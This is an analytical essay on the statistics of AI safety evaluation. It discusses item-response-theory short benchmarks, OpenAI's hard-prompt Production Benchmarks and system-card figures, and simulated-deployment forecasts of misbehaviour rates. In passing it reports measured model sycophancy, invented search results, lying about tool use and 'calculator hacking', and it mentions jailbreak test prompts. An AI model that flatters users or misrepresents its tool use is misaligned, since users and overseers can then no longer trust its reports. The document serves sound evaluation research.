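Safety evaluations have no fixed body of content like the one an exam covers. An exam board can write a syllabus, publish it and keep it fixed for the year, though even a fixed syllabus is hard to write well. Popham recalls specialists who took three to five single-spaced pages to describe one domain, and teachers who didn't have the patience to read them. For a chatbot, the nearest thing to a syllabus is what its users ask, which they can change at any time.

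Suppose users who get a refusal start to share wordings that work, and very hard prompts rise from 2 to 4 percent of risky requests while easy prompts fall to 88 percent. Model A's failure rate on risky requests rises from 2.7 to 4.5 percent, although the model hasn't changed. With a random sample of 10,000 of the old requests, the standard error of A's rate would have been only 0.16 percentage points. The increase is about eleven times as large, and generalizability theory's formulas don't account for it because they cover only the random error from sampling a fixed set of items. If risky requests also became three times as common, the number of harmful responses would rise about fivefold.

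Preparing for a test also means something different in safety evaluation, because no list of prompts can contain everything users will type. A spelling list can contain everything the course is meant to teach, so a student who memorises all 250 words has done what the teacher wanted. A developer who trains a model to refuse every prompt on a published test has learned little about how it will respond to the same requests when they are worded differently. Schools have a similar problem when teachers drill pupils on old exam questions.

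Pass marks for students also tend to allow more errors than safety standards do. A teacher can certify a pupil who misspells one word in ten, and a sample of 50 words will show several mistakes. The harm rate a company would accept might be so low that a random sample of ordinary requests produced no harmful responses.

Hambleton and Novick suggest checking a mastery test against a student's later performance, such as in the next unit of the course or in a job. The equivalent for a safety test would be to compare the rate testers estimated before release with the rate in real conversations afterwards.

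## Safety benchmarks shortened with item response theory

Two groups of researchers applied item response theory (IRT) to AI safety benchmarks in 2026. In June, Spagliardi and colleagues published a study of whether a short test can rank models in the same order as a full benchmark. In August, Fonseca Rivera and colleagues, two of whom work at the UK government's AI Security Institute, published a study mainly of how closely a short test can estimate the full benchmark's score.

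### Ranking models from a few items

Spagliardi and colleagues used six benchmarks. Four (AIR-Bench 2024, Anthropic Red Team, HarmBench and SimpleSafetyTests) consist of requests that a safe model should refuse or handle carefully. The researchers took existing responses to these requests from HELM Safety, a public leaderboard run at Stanford, and counted a response as safe only if the judge gave it the top grade. The other two, SafetyBench and WMDP, are multiple-choice tests that the researchers ran themselves on 29 models for about $100. WMDP asks about biology that could help someone make a bioweapon, so a wrong answer counts as safe.

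In each trial they held out ten models at random, fitted the two-parameter model to the rest, and gave the ten an adaptive test. They then ranked the ten by estimated ability and by full-benchmark score, and compared the two rankings using the Spearman correlation, which is 1 when rankings are the same and about 0 when they are unrelated. With ten models, a correlation of 0.91 means that a typical model's rank on the adaptive test is about one place from its rank on the full benchmark. The table shows averages over 70 to 100 trials, at the number of items where the adaptive test first reached 0.90. The test never reached 0.90 on SafetyBench, so the table shows its result at 3,000 items.

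| Benchmark | Items in full | Items in short test | Correlation, adaptive | Correlation, random items |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIR-Bench 2024 | 5,694 | 6 | 0.91 | 0.73 |
| Anthropic Red Team | 1,000 | 51 | 0.91 | 0.78 |
| HarmBench | 400 | 17 | 0.90 | 0.92 |
| SafetyBench | 11,435 | 3,000 | 0.82 | 0.97 |
| SimpleSafetyTests | 100 | 20 | 0.91 | 0.75 |
| WMDP (biology) | 1,273 | 78 | 0.90 | 0.86 |

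Using six prompts instead of 5,694 cuts the number of prompts by 99.9 percent. Giving every model the same six prompts worked nearly as well, at 0.88. But the adaptive test's advantage over random selection shrinks quickly as more items are used. With 38 AIR-Bench items, the adaptive test reached 0.94 and random selection 0.93. Spagliardi and colleagues explain that AIR-Bench has only a few sharply discriminating items. An adaptive test selects these first, and a larger random sample includes some of them by chance.

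On HarmBench, random selection did as well as any method based on IRT, perhaps because models differ so much on this benchmark that almost any 17 prompts will show it. Spagliardi and colleagues suggest instead that models vary little on HarmBench. That explanation seems less likely, because *Searching for "Harmful Refusal"* (Stewart, Botter and colleagues, 2026) examined a later release of the same leaderboard and found that HarmBench was the only one of its four refusal tests that still separated the models well. The average pass rate was 67 percent on HarmBench and 92 to 94 percent on the other three.

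The adaptive test failed most clearly on SafetyBench. With 19 items it reached 0.71, against 0.46 for random selection, but random selection reached 0.90 with about 556 items and the adaptive test still hadn't with 3,000. Holding out ten of the 29 models left only 19 for calibration, and the researchers had to estimate two parameters for each of 11,435 items from those models' responses. Many items that seemed to distinguish well between models therefore probably did so by chance.

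Fonseca Rivera and colleagues measured how common such flukes are in their larger cohort. They split the models in half, fitted each half separately, and selected the 25 items with the highest discrimination in one half. In the other half, those items kept only 28 percent of their discrimination on the benchmark AdvBench and 38 percent on HarmBench. Adding assumptions that discourage extreme values raised these figures to 68 and 76 percent. Spagliardi and colleagues made similar assumptions but had far fewer models.

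A Spearman correlation measures how well two rankings agree, not whether the failure rates behind them match. If a short test had made every model's failure rate ten times too high, the ranking and the correlation of 0.91 would be unchanged.

### Models that all score above 95 percent

Anthropic Red Team consists of prompts from people who were trying to get harmful responses out of a model. Current models do well on it. In Spagliardi and colleagues' data, 67 of the 77 models have safety scores above 0.95, but the estimated abilities of those 67 range from 1.19 to 6.06. The researchers say that models scoring 0.957 and 0.999 can differ by nearly five units of ability.

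Those two scores correspond to failure rates of 4.3 percent and 0.1 percent, or 43 prompts out of 1,000 against one, although they look almost the same. The ability scale shows the difference more clearly because it behaves roughly like the logarithm of the odds of a safe response, which are about 22 to 1 for one model and 999 to 1 for the other. This helps someone choose the safer model, but converting the scores to failure rates would also have shown the difference, without a fitted model.

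Ability estimates also don't show how often a model fails or how little evidence there is at the top of the scale. Readers can't tell from the estimates alone that a model with an ability of 6.06 failed one prompt in 1,000, or that one with an ability of 1.19 responds safely more than 95 percent of the time. One failure in 1,000 independent responses is compatible with an underlying failure rate of about 0.003 to 0.56 percent. If all 1,000 items had a discrimination of 1 and the same difficulty, the ability estimate would have a standard error of about 0.15 for the model with 43 failures and 0.7 for the model with one. Half of the information about the safer model would then come from the assumption that abilities are normally distributed.

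### Recovering the full score

Fonseca Rivera and colleagues collected the responses themselves from up to 192 models, with one response per model for each item. Five of their eight benchmarks reward a model for refusing harmful requests: AdvBench, HarmBench, SORRY-Bench, Do-Not-Answer and the Adversarial Humanities Benchmark. OR-Bench-Hard rewards it for answering harmless requests that look harmful. TruthfulQA rewards truthful answers, and Health-ORSC tests how a model handles health questions that could be harmful in context.

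For each of 20 random splits, they calibrated the items on 75 percent of the models and evaluated the short tests on the rest. Their main criterion was the root mean squared error of the predicted full score, a measure of typical error that gives large errors extra weight, which is stricter than checking only how the models rank.

An adaptive test's raw score can't serve as the prediction, since it tends towards 50 percent for every model. So the researchers added a regression step:

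1. For each calibration model, work out the score it would have had on the short test, the ability estimated from that test, and its score on the full benchmark.
2. Fit a spline, a smooth curve made of short pieces joined end to end, that predicts the full score from the other two numbers.
3. Give the short test to a new model and read its predicted full score off the curve.

Suppose calibration models with five successes on ten adaptive HarmBench items and an estimated ability near 1 averaged 85 percent on the full benchmark. The regression would then predict about 85 percent for a new model with the same results, rather than its raw success rate of 50 percent. Random item sets went through the same regression, so any remaining difference between the methods comes from the choice of items.

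With about ten items, the adaptive test's error was 18 to 34 percent lower than random selection's on HarmBench, SORRY-Bench and OR-Bench-Hard. At that length, the adaptive test ranked the models with correlations of 0.92 to 0.94. At 25 items, its error was only 4 to 21 percent lower, and at 50 items random selection did as well or better on five of the eight benchmarks. Adaptive selection therefore helps most when a tester can run only a few prompts. With 50 prompts, a tester loses little by drawing them at random, and can also use the random sample to estimate the pool's failure rate in the ordinary way.

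A fixed 25-item test of truthfulness predicted TruthfulQA scores with an error of 0.052, or about five percentage points, compared with 0.065 for random items. An error of five points may not matter much if models' scores are spread over tens of points, but on Anthropic Red Team it would be larger than the difference between failure rates of 4.3 and 0.1 percent.

The "full" score also leaves out 188 of the suite's original 5,255 items. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues dropped items that had no usable scores or on which every model had the same result, leaving 5,067. Dropping them doesn't affect a ranking, but it changes a model's failure rate by an amount that depends on the missing results. A model that fails 10 percent of the remaining items would have a failure rate of 9.6 percent on the original suite if it handled all 188 correctly, and 13.2 percent if it failed them all. For a model that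 fails 0.1 percent of the remaining items, the original rate could be anything from just under 0.1 percent to 3.7 percent.

### Predicting a pool rate from a fitted model

The raw average over selected items gives the wrong failure rate, as the covariance formula predicts. Defenders of IRT reasonably reply that nobody who uses it properly would report that average. *Efficient Benchmarking in Production* (She and Lin, 2026) gives the clearest version of this reply. Its adaptive test chooses informative questions instead of representative ones, so the raw pass rate isn't expected to match the full benchmark's. The paper instead uses the fitted model to fill in the missing responses.

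The method comes from Maia Polo, Weber and colleagues (2024), in *tinyBenchmarks*, who used 100 questions to estimate accuracy on MMLU, a general-knowledge test with about 14,000 questions, to within about two percentage points on average. Once a tester has estimated a new model's ability, the calibrated items' curves give its chance of failing each item it never saw. For a pool of N items,

predicted pool rate = [failures on the items given + sum of (1 − P(θ)) over the items not given] / N

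When the short test is a tiny part of the pool, this is nearly the average of 1 − P(θ) over all the items.

In the earlier worked example, model A fails about 8 of the 80 discriminating prompts, which gives a misleading failure rate of 10 percent. Suppose the fitted curves give A, at its estimated ability, a 0.1 percent chance of failing each of the 900 easy prompts and a 90 percent chance of failing each of the 20 very hard ones. A's predicted failures then total 8 + 0.9 + 18 = 26.9, or 2.69 percent of the pool, which is correct. The same calculation for model B gives 5.09 percent, also correct. A tester can therefore estimate the pool's failure rate from an adaptive or hard-item test, provided they kept and calibrated the whole pool.

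But 18.9 of A's 26.9 predicted failures are on prompts that nobody sent to A, so about 70 percent of the estimate comes from the curves. Maia Polo and colleagues claim that the bias is small "if the IRT model is reasonably specified". For safety tests, meeting that condition requires curves that stay accurate for very safe models, calibration models that resemble the new one, and a single ability that explains all the responses.

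### Very safe models

Spagliardi and colleagues checked their fit by comparing, for each item, the share of models that responded safely with the share the fitted curves predicted. The typical difference was at most 0.04 on every benchmark. They note that they ran this check on the same data they used for fitting. The check is also easy to pass, because each item has its own difficulty parameter, and fitting that parameter brings the average predicted probability close to the observed share almost automatically. The curve could still be wrong for the safest few models.

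In the two-parameter model, the chance of a safe response approaches 100 percent as ability rises. Real AI models may level off lower, because they occasionally lapse or because the judge sometimes labels a harmless response as harmful. Suppose the fitted curves give a very safe model a 0.01 percent chance of failing each of the 900 easy prompts, but in practice its responses are labeled harmful 0.5 percent of the time. The curves predict 0.09 failures on those prompts, while the true expected number is 4.5. The prediction is fifty times too low, though the model's rank may not change.

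Fonseca Rivera and colleagues tried adding a floor to each item's curve, and then a ceiling as well. The floor improved one measure of fit on HarmBench only, perhaps because a lenient judge lets some harmful responses pass. The ceiling never helped, but on several benchmarks the version with a ceiling fitted worse than the one without it, a sign that the computation had failed. The result therefore isn't evidence that safe models have no lapses. About 170 models are also too few to locate a ceiling at 99.5 percent for each item.

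### Models unlike the calibration cohort

An ability of 1.2 usually means 1.2 standard deviations above the average of the calibration group. *An Anchored Logistic Family for Bounded Trait Measurement and Growth* (2026) argues that IRT shifts a score's dependence from the test items to the calibration population rather than removing it, and the reported score doesn't show which population was used. If a laboratory recalibrated a benchmark on a safer group of models, a model with the same responses would get a lower ability estimate.

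Spagliardi and colleagues (2026) write that an item's difficulty and discrimination depend on the group of models tested. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues say in a post about their 2026 study that future models will need their own calibration and validation.

Neither study tested how much this matters, because both chose their held-out models at random. In Fonseca Rivera and colleagues' cohort, 36 of the 192 models come from Alibaba, nearly all from its Qwen family, so a held-out Qwen model nearly always had closely related models in the calibration set. A laboratory predicting the behaviour of a new model before release faces a harder task, because that model may be safer than any in the cohort or trained in a new way.

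The best evidence on how IRT-based methods handle models unlike those used for calibration comes from capability benchmarks. In *Efficient Benchmarking Is Just Feature Selection and Multiple Regression*, Bowyer, Locatelli and Cao (2026) calibrated an IRT-based method from tinyBenchmarks on the weaker half of models and tested it on the top 30 percent. Its error rose from 2.35 to 4.28 points. The error of a plain random sample rose only from 3.54 to 3.82, so random sampling, which had been clearly less accurate, became slightly more accurate. Holding out a whole family of models raised the IRT method's error only to about 2.6 points. If safety benchmarks behave similarly, a model from a new developer should increase the error less than a model whose level of safety is outside the calibrated range.

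*Beyond Fixed Benchmarks and Worst-Case Attacks* (2026) describes a method that keeps an item only if at least one model in a reference panel passes it between 20 and 80 percent of the time. If a new model falls outside the panel's range, few of the remaining items may be near its level, which makes its ability hard to estimate. The paper proposes generating new items at that level and placing them on the existing scale.

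New items need calibration too, which normally means sending each of them to dozens of models. To avoid this, Truong and colleagues developed a method they call amortized calibration. They use a language model to turn each question's text into a list of 4,096 numbers, then fit a formula that predicts the question's difficulty from those numbers. Across 22 datasets and 172 models, including AIR-Bench, this worked about as well as calibrating every question directly. They also trained a language model to write questions of a requested difficulty. It produces 64 candidates, and the researchers keep the one whose predicted difficulty is closest to the target. As a check, they compared eight models' abilities on the original AIR-Bench questions with their abilities on generated ones and found a correlation of 0.81.

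Truong and colleagues report that adaptive testing needed 53 percent fewer questions than random testing on average, and up to 86 percent fewer. These figures come from simulated test-takers, so they assume that the fitted model is right. Generating questions helps with ranking because the tester can always find another borderline prompt. It makes absolute risk harder to estimate, because the tester chooses how hard the prompts are and can make the raw failure rate as high or as low as they like. That rate also doesn't describe any existing benchmark. The ability estimates have limited use on their own too. For four versions of OpenAI's GPT-3.5, the abilities on AIR-Bench ranged from −0.63 to 0.99, which shows that some versions were safer but not how many harmful responses any of them gave.

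### More than one kind of safety

Fonseca Rivera and colleagues estimated each model's ability separately on each of their eight benchmarks, then looked for common factors behind those abilities. One factor explained 47 percent of the variance, two explained 69 percent and three explained 77 percent. They call the three factors refusal strictness, truthfulness and contextual harm, but they firmly conclude only that there are at least two.

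Models that did well on HarmBench also tended to do well on SORRY-Bench (correlation 0.89). Both benchmarks correlated negatively with OR-Bench-Hard (−0.67 to −0.77), because models that refuse more harmful requests also tend to refuse more harmless ones. Truthfulness was almost uncorrelated with refusal strictness.

This rules out a single safety ability across all eight benchmarks, but each benchmark could still measure a single ability, and both studies fitted each benchmark separately. Stewart and colleagues tested whether one ability is enough for HarmBench, using 81 models and 398 of its items from the same leaderboard that Spagliardi and colleagues used. HarmBench has direct harmful requests, requests embedded in a longer context, and requests to reproduce copyrighted text.

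Stewart and colleagues hid a fifth of the responses, fitted several statistical models to the rest, and scored the predictions by log-loss, which is lower when a model gives higher probabilities to what happened. Predicting a 67 percent chance of passing for every response would score about 0.63. The two-parameter model with one ability scored 0.470, and the best model with one ability scored 0.322. A model with separate abilities for the three kinds of request scored 0.258. The copyright ability correlated least with the other two, at 0.45 and 0.60, while those two correlated at 0.79 with each other. Whether an AI model recites song lyrics probably depends on what it memorised in training as well as on how readily it refuses. Without the copyright items, a model with two abilities still predicted better than a model with one, but the scores were closer, at 0.278 and 0.293.

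An adaptive test that skips a category of prompts can produce a misleading predicted pool rate. HarmBench has 200 direct, 100 contextual and 100 copyright prompts. A model might fail 5 percent of the direct prompts, 10 percent of the contextual ones and 80 percent of the copyright ones, for a true failure rate of 25 percent. If an adaptive test happened to use only direct and contextual prompts, the model would look very safe. If the one-ability curves then gave it a 10 percent chance of failing each copyright prompt, the predicted pool rate would be 7.5 percent, which is far too low even if the estimated ability had a small standard error.

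It can also bias comparisons between developers. Stewart and colleagues matched OpenAI and Anthropic models on overall ability and still found 13 items on which the two groups differed by more than chance would explain. When they matched the models separately on each kind of request, only one such item remained. They warn that the separate estimates may have absorbed real differences between the developers.

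*BenchMIRT* (2026), from the nonprofit AI laboratory Ai2, casts doubt on what WMDP, one of Spagliardi and colleagues' benchmarks, measures. It fitted several abilities at once to results from 100 models on 16 benchmarks and found two main ones, safety and general reasoning. WMDP scores had a correlation of −0.89 with general reasoning and no significant correlation with safety. The models ranked "safest" on WMDP are mostly the ones that know the least. A 78-item test may recover that ranking efficiently, but a weak model at the top could still agree to every harmful request.

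Item response models with several abilities can remove some of the error that comes from assuming only one. In a test on a data-analysis assistant in daily use, She and Lin calibrated on earlier runs and predicted later ones. With 100 of 519 questions, the average error was 2.92 points with one ability, no better than random sampling, and 1.97 points with several. Their benchmark measures capability, and they had 287 earlier runs of a single assistant. When Fonseca Rivera and colleagues fitted a model with several abilities to all their safety items, it needed up to 25,000 parameters, and they had data from only 134 AI models.

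An average over several benchmarks needs even more care. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues found that 25 adaptive items recovered the ranking on a plain average of HarmBench, SORRY-Bench and OR-Bench-Hard with a correlation of 0.79. When they reversed OR-Bench-Hard, so that all three scores rose with refusal strictness, the correlation increased to 0.96. But the reversed score rewards refusing harmless requests, so a model that refused everything would rank first. This average is easy to measure with a short test, but a company that wants a useful chatbot would have no reason to use it to choose a model. The researchers recommend reporting the abilities separately and justifying the weights in any combined score.

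### From the full benchmark to deployment

Even if all these problems were solved and six prompts could predict a model's failure rate on AIR-Bench without error, the tester would learn only what running all 5,694 prompts would have shown. Those prompts cover 314 categories of risk drawn from regulations and company policies, with an average of about 18 prompts per category. The number of prompts in each category was not based on how often users make that kind of request.

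Fonseca Rivera and colleagues write that a short test can show that fewer items reproduce the full benchmark, but "it does not show that the benchmark predicts safety in deployment". Neither study compared benchmark scores with what the same models do in real conversations.

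## OpenAI's hard prompts and its simulated deployments

Because OpenAI runs ChatGPT, it has a record of what people ask chatbots in ordinary use, which the makers of the benchmarks in the previous section lacked. It publishes each new model's scores on a set of hard prompts. In 2026 it also began to estimate how often some models would break its rules in everyday conversations, so several models have both hard-prompt scores and an estimated rate of violations.

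### Why OpenAI switched to hard prompts

OpenAI reports its safety tests in system cards, which it publishes alongside new models. It used to rely on a standard set of requests for content that its policies forbid, such as hate speech or advice on committing a crime. By the time of the *GPT-5 System Card* (2025), its recent models passed almost every item, so few items could help rank them. The company wrote that the set "no longer provides a useful signal" of small changes in safety.

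OpenAI calls the replacement Production Benchmarks ("production" is the industry term for real use). It consists of ChatGPT conversations, many with several rounds of messages, that OpenAI chose because its existing models had not handled them well. The GPT-5 card describes the conversations as representative of production data, which is easy to misread. Later cards describe them as representative of challenging examples from production data, and add that "error rates are not representative of average production traffic."

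That warning appears in OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 Instant System Card* (May 2026), which compares GPT-5.5 Instant, a fast model for everyday questions, with its predecessor, GPT-5.3 Instant. The table shows the published scores as failure rates.

| Category | GPT-5.3 Instant | GPT-5.5 Instant | Significant change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Violent crime | 7.5% | 6.6% | No |
| Non-violent crime | 7.3% | 4.3% | No |
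| Extremism | 0% | 5.7% | No |
| Hate | 9.6% | 17.3% | No |
| Self-harm | 11.6% | 12.2% | No |
| Gore | 13.3% | 29.7% | Yes |
| Sexual content | 14.3% | 19.4% | Yes |
| Sexual content about minors | 15.5% | 19.0% | No |

OpenAI tested both models on the same prompts, so it used an exact paired McNemar test, which ignores every prompt on which the two models had the same result. If the models were equally safe, each remaining prompt would be equally likely to be a failure by either model, like a coin toss. Suppose the models differ on 20 prompts, and the new model fails on 15 of them. A fair coin gives a split at least that uneven about 4 percent of the time, which is below the usual 5 percent threshold. A split of 14 to 6 would not be significant, because a fair coin gives a split at least that uneven about 12 percent of the time.

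OpenAI calls the two models comparable in the six categories without a significant change, but the results don't support that claim. In the extremism category, the scores of recent Instant models are consistent with a set of only 53 prompts, of which GPT-5.5 Instant would have failed three and GPT-5.3 Instant none. If each of the three failures were equally likely to come from either model, all three would come from the same model 25 percent of the time. With no failures by the old model, the new one would have needed to fail at least six prompts, or 11 percent of the set, for the difference to be statistically significant. The extremism result is therefore weak evidence of a problem and no evidence that the models are equally safe.

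A parent or a business also can't learn from the table how much gore ChatGPT produces. The failure rate on hard prompts more than doubled, but the rate in ordinary use could have doubled, stayed the same or fallen. OpenAI runs these tests without the product's other safeguards, and it applies an extra safeguard to keep graphic erotic content from reaching users.

Changes in hard-prompt scores don't always match changes in real use. In the GPT-5.5 Instant card's tests, where a simulated user tries to draw the model into an unhealthy emotional relationship, the failure rate rose from 0.5 to 3.7 percent of responses, though the change wasn't significant. OpenAI saw no increase in such responses when it tried the model on real users, and it promised to investigate the disparity. For GPT-5, however, a test of sycophancy (flattering users or agreeing with them too readily) matched real use quite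 well. The score on fixed prompts fell by 64 percent compared with the previous model, and in early trials the prevalence of sycophancy fell by 69 percent among free users and 75 percent among paying ones.

### A bias score divided by ten

The GPT-5.5 Instant card also reports a test of gender bias. A user gives a name more common among men, such as Brian, or among women, such as Ashley, and then asks for something like a fairy tale. GPT-4o, an older OpenAI model, rates whether the responses differ in a way that reflects a harmful stereotype. OpenAI chose the test's more than 600 prompts because an older model, GPT-4o-mini, often gave biased responses to them. The company describes the prompts as "an order of magnitude more difficult than standard production traffic".

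OpenAI then divides the score by ten and presents the result as the expected difference in biased answers. After this division, GPT-5.5 Instant scored 0.0101 and GPT-5.3 Instant scored 0.0072, with overlapping confidence intervals. Their original scores on the prompts were therefore 0.101 and 0.072.

Dividing every score by ten can't change the ranking or the significance of a difference. It turns a score on hard prompts into an estimate for ordinary use, and the estimate is right only if the model under test is ten times as biased on the hard prompts as on ordinary requests. The card doesn't report the comparison needed to justify the divisor. OpenAI would need to swap the names in a random sample of ordinary requests, measure the bias of several models on both those requests and the hard prompts, and show that the ratio stays close to ten.

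The ratio probably varies. The hard prompts are ones on which GPT-4o-mini did badly, so the ratio is probably higher for GPT-4o-mini than for a model whose biases appear on other prompts. In the earlier worked example, the same selection multiplied model A's failure rate by 3.7 and model B's by 7.9. Training can also change the ratio. Suppose a model gives biased answers to 10 percent of the hard prompts and 1 percent of ordinary requests, so dividing the hard-prompt rate by ten gives the ordinary rate. Its developer then trains it on similar prompts, which lowers the hard-prompt rate to 5 percent but leaves the ordinary rate unchanged. If the developer still divides by ten, it will publish a figure of 0.5 percent, half the true rate.

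### Selecting a model's past failures

A hard-prompt set can also produce the wrong ranking, depending on which model's failures it includes. Suppose two equally safe models, A and B, each fail 20 of the same 1,000 prompts, with no overlap between their failures. A's developer then tests both models on the 20 prompts that A failed. If the results are repeatable, A fails all 20 and B fails none.

Combining each model's 20 failures gives a fairer test, since A and B then each fail half of the 40 prompts. But the combined set would still favour a new model that fails on other prompts, like model C in the earlier example.

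Some failures also happen by chance, because a chatbot's responses vary from one run to the next. Suppose A always fails 10 of the 1,000 prompts and has a 1 percent chance of failing each of the others. It will fail about 20 in a single run, half of them by chance. If the developer runs A again on those 20, it will fail about 10. Its failure rate on those prompts has fallen from 100 to 50 percent, although the model hasn't changed. Statisticians call this *regression to the mean*. Results picked for being extreme are partly due to luck, which doesn't carry over to the next test.

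A developer who compared A's original 100 percent failure rate with a successor's 50 percent would wrongly conclude that the successor had improved. OpenAI avoids this mistake because it scores older models by running recent versions of them, not by counting the failures that put the prompts in the set. Rerunning the old model removes the effect of luck in choosing the prompts, but the test is still unfair. In the example, A still fails half of its 20 prompts, while B fails about 1 percent of them, even though B always fails 10 other prompts.

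OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports a test that uses jailbreaks, which are prompts that try to trick a model into ignoring its safety training. Astra refused more often than GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, but OpenAI writes that the older models' lower scores are "expected" because other AI models wrote the prompts specifically to defeat earlier GPT models. Half of the prompts came from an attacking model that OpenAI had not used in Astra's training. This partly checks whether Astra scored well because it had learned one attacker's habits, but it does not remove the older models' disadvantage.

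In *GPT-5.6*, the blogger thezvi raised a similar worry about a test of factual errors that OpenAI built from conversations where users had flagged an earlier model's mistake. GPT-5.6 Sol made slightly fewer errors than GPT-5.5, but the test may contain many of GPT-5.5's own failures. The blogger wanted results for older models too, which would help show whether GPT-5.5 was at a special disadvantage.

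OpenAI doesn't name the "existing models" whose failures supplied the Production Benchmarks, so it isn't clear which of the two Instant models, if either, this bias favours. If GPT-5.3 Instant was one of them, the set favours GPT-5.5 Instant, and the increase in gore is more worrying than it looks. If they were all older than GPT-5.3 Instant, the comparison is fairer.

### Replaying conversations with a new model

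To estimate a deployment rate, a tester needs prompts chosen without regard to how any model handled them. In June 2026, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, described how OpenAI does this:

1. Draw user messages at random from recent conversations with the current model. Keep each conversation up to that message, which the researchers call the *prefix*, and discard the rest.
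2. Have the new model write the next response.
3. Search the responses for kinds of misbehaviour that nobody has listed yet.
4. Have a judge label each response for each known kind of misbehaviour. The share of responses with a given label is the forecast.
5. After release, have the same judge label a random sample of the new model's real responses, and compare the rates.

The random draw includes each kind of request about as often as users send it, so there is no need to estimate the prevalences (the q's in the formula for the deployment rate) separately. Someone who has only a public benchmark must get them from another source.

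The researchers used about 1.3 million conversations from August 2025 to March 2026, with four "Thinking" models from GPT-5 to GPT-5.4, which reason at length before they respond. They forecast the rates of 20 kinds of misbehaviour for GPT-5.4. Eleven concern what the model says on sensitive subjects, such as hate or self-harm, and the other nine are mostly forms of dishonesty, such as inventing web search results. GPT-5 Thinking was the judge.

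They first tested how well the simulation and the hard-prompt scores predicted whether each rate would go up or down with the new model. Hard-prompt scores exist for nine of the categories, so three new models give 27 comparisons. The simulation predicted the direction correctly in 20 of them, and the hard prompts in 16. In the 13 comparisons where the rate in real use changed by a factor of at least 1.5, the simulation was right 12 times and the hard prompts seven times.

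The gap between 12 and 7 is less conclusive than it looks. Three of the hard prompts' six misses were in extremism, where no model had failed a single prompt, so the scores could not predict a direction. In the other three, the hard prompts predicted the wrong direction. For example, GPT-5.1 failed more of the hard prompts about violent crime than GPT-5 had (4.1 percent against 1.8), but its rate in real use was lower (19.7 per 100,000 responses against 35.2). The simulation was right in five of the cases the hard prompts missed, and the hard prompts were right in none that the simulation missed. If the two methods were equally accurate, a five-to-nothing split in either direction would occur about 6 percent of the time under McNemar's test. Without the extremism cases, the split is only two to nothing.

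The simulation has a clearer advantage in estimating how often failures occur in real use. OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026), a summary of the research, gives the median error as a factor of 1.5. If the true rate is 10 per 100,000, a forecast off by that factor would be 15 or about 6.7. An error of that size is small enough to distinguish ten harmful responses a day from ten thousand. The failure rates on hard prompts, by contrast, were often hundreds of times the rates in real use.

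### Converting hard-prompt scores into rates

To compare the two methods on rates as well, Williams and colleagues had to convert each hard-prompt score into a forecast. For each category, they fitted a straight line to the logarithms of two numbers from GPT-5, GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2:

log(rate in real use) = α × log(hard-prompt failure rate) + β

They then put GPT-5.4's hard-prompt failure rate into the formula. Because zero has no logarithm, they first added half a failure to each failure count and one response to each response count. If α were 1, the two rates would be proportional, and dividing by a fixed number, like the ten in the bias test, would be correct.

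For sexual content, the three earlier models failed 5.4, 6.6 and 3.9 percent of the hard prompts, and their rates in real use were 69, 53 and 89 per 100,000. The model with the most failures on the hard prompts had the lowest rate in real use, so the fitted α is about −0.96. GPT-5.4 failed 6.7 percent of the prompts, which gave a forecast of 54 per 100,000, but the measured rate was 110.

For non-violent crime, GPT-5.4 failed none of the hard prompts. The formula gave a failure rate of 0.7 per 100,000, but the measured rate was 11.4, about 16 times higher. A model that passes every prompt in a small set may still fail at a rate that matters when millions of people use it.

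The results for hate show what happens to a fixed divisor:

| Model | Failure rate on hard prompts | Rate in real use, per 100,000 | Divisor needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 11.7% | 11.4 | 1,026 |
| GPT-5.1 | 15.9% | 38.0 | 418 |
| GPT-5.2 | 2.1% | 17.8 | 118 |
| GPT-5.4 | 5.7% | 39.0 | 146 |

GPT-5.4 failed about half as many of the hard prompts as GPT-5 did, but its rate of hateful responses in real use was more than three times as high. Users' requests also changed between August 2025 and March 2026, so the change of model may not explain all of the increase. Applying the divisor calculated from GPT-5 would have given a forecast of about 5.6 hateful responses per 100,000 for GPT-5.4, a seventh of the measured rate.

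The hard prompts were at a disadvantage in this comparison, because the line used to convert their scores has two unknowns and was fitted to only three earlier models, and OpenAI never designed the set for this purpose. Even so, the simulation beat the converted scores in only six of the nine categories. It did better on average (p = 0.047), but the researchers don't count this as confirmation because they had corrected an error in the conversion after seeing the outcomes.

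### Where the forecasts failed

The simulation did less well against the simple forecast that each rate would stay the same as for the previous model. The researchers had planned to show that the simulation was better on average, but the test didn't support this (p = 0.66). Its average score was slightly worse, although it scored better in 11 of the 20 categories.

The score they had chosen in advance was the binomial log-likelihood, which is higher when the forecast makes the observed count more probable. Errors on common behaviours affect it most. The simulation forecast that GPT-5.4 would state things it believes to be false at a rate of 127 per 100,000. The measured rate was 322, and GPT-5.2's had been 268. This category lowered the simulation's score more than any other. The simulation's largest success was on lying about tools, where it forecast 198, the measured rate was 207, and GPT-5.2's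 rate had been only 65.

Williams and colleagues point out that the simulation did better where it mattered, in the categories whose rates changed by a factor of at least 1.5. It came closer to the new rate than the old rate did in eight of those 11 categories, and in three of the other nine. Part of this contrast is automatic, because the old rate is a good forecast only when the rate hardly changes, and nobody knows before release which rates will change a lot. Still, a developer wants a warning of large changes, which a forecast of no change can never give.

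The worst forecast was for *calculator hacking*, in which the model uses its web browser to do arithmetic but behaves as though it had looked something up. The simulation forecast 1.7 cases per 100,000 responses from GPT-5.4, but the measured rate was 35.2, about 21 times as high. GPT-5.2's earlier rate of 11.0 would have been much closer.

To find the cause of such errors, the researchers replayed GPT-5.4's conversations with GPT-5.4 itself. The model and the requests were the same, so any difference from the measured rates had to come from the simulation. The simulation caused most of the largest errors. The researchers suspect that the main cause was software that generated responses differently from the live product, and they write that they have since fixed this problem. With a perfect simulation, the largest error would have been a factor of about 2.5. That is encouraging, because engineers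 can fix software more easily than they can predict how users will change.

OpenAI registered its first forecasts on March 6, 2026, around the time of GPT-5.4's release. The researchers then improved the simulation and registered new forecasts on April 20, a day before they looked at the outcomes. They therefore couldn't have fitted the April forecasts to the outcomes, but these forecasts came too late to inform the release decision. The March forecasts had no significant advantage over either the old rates (p = 0.64) or the converted hard-prompt scores (p = 0.13).

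Several other limits apply even to a perfect simulation:

- **One response at a time.** The new model writes only the next response, in a conversation that an older model has shaped up to that point. It never meets the user's reaction to its own words. In early trials, simulating more turns didn't noticeably improve the estimates.
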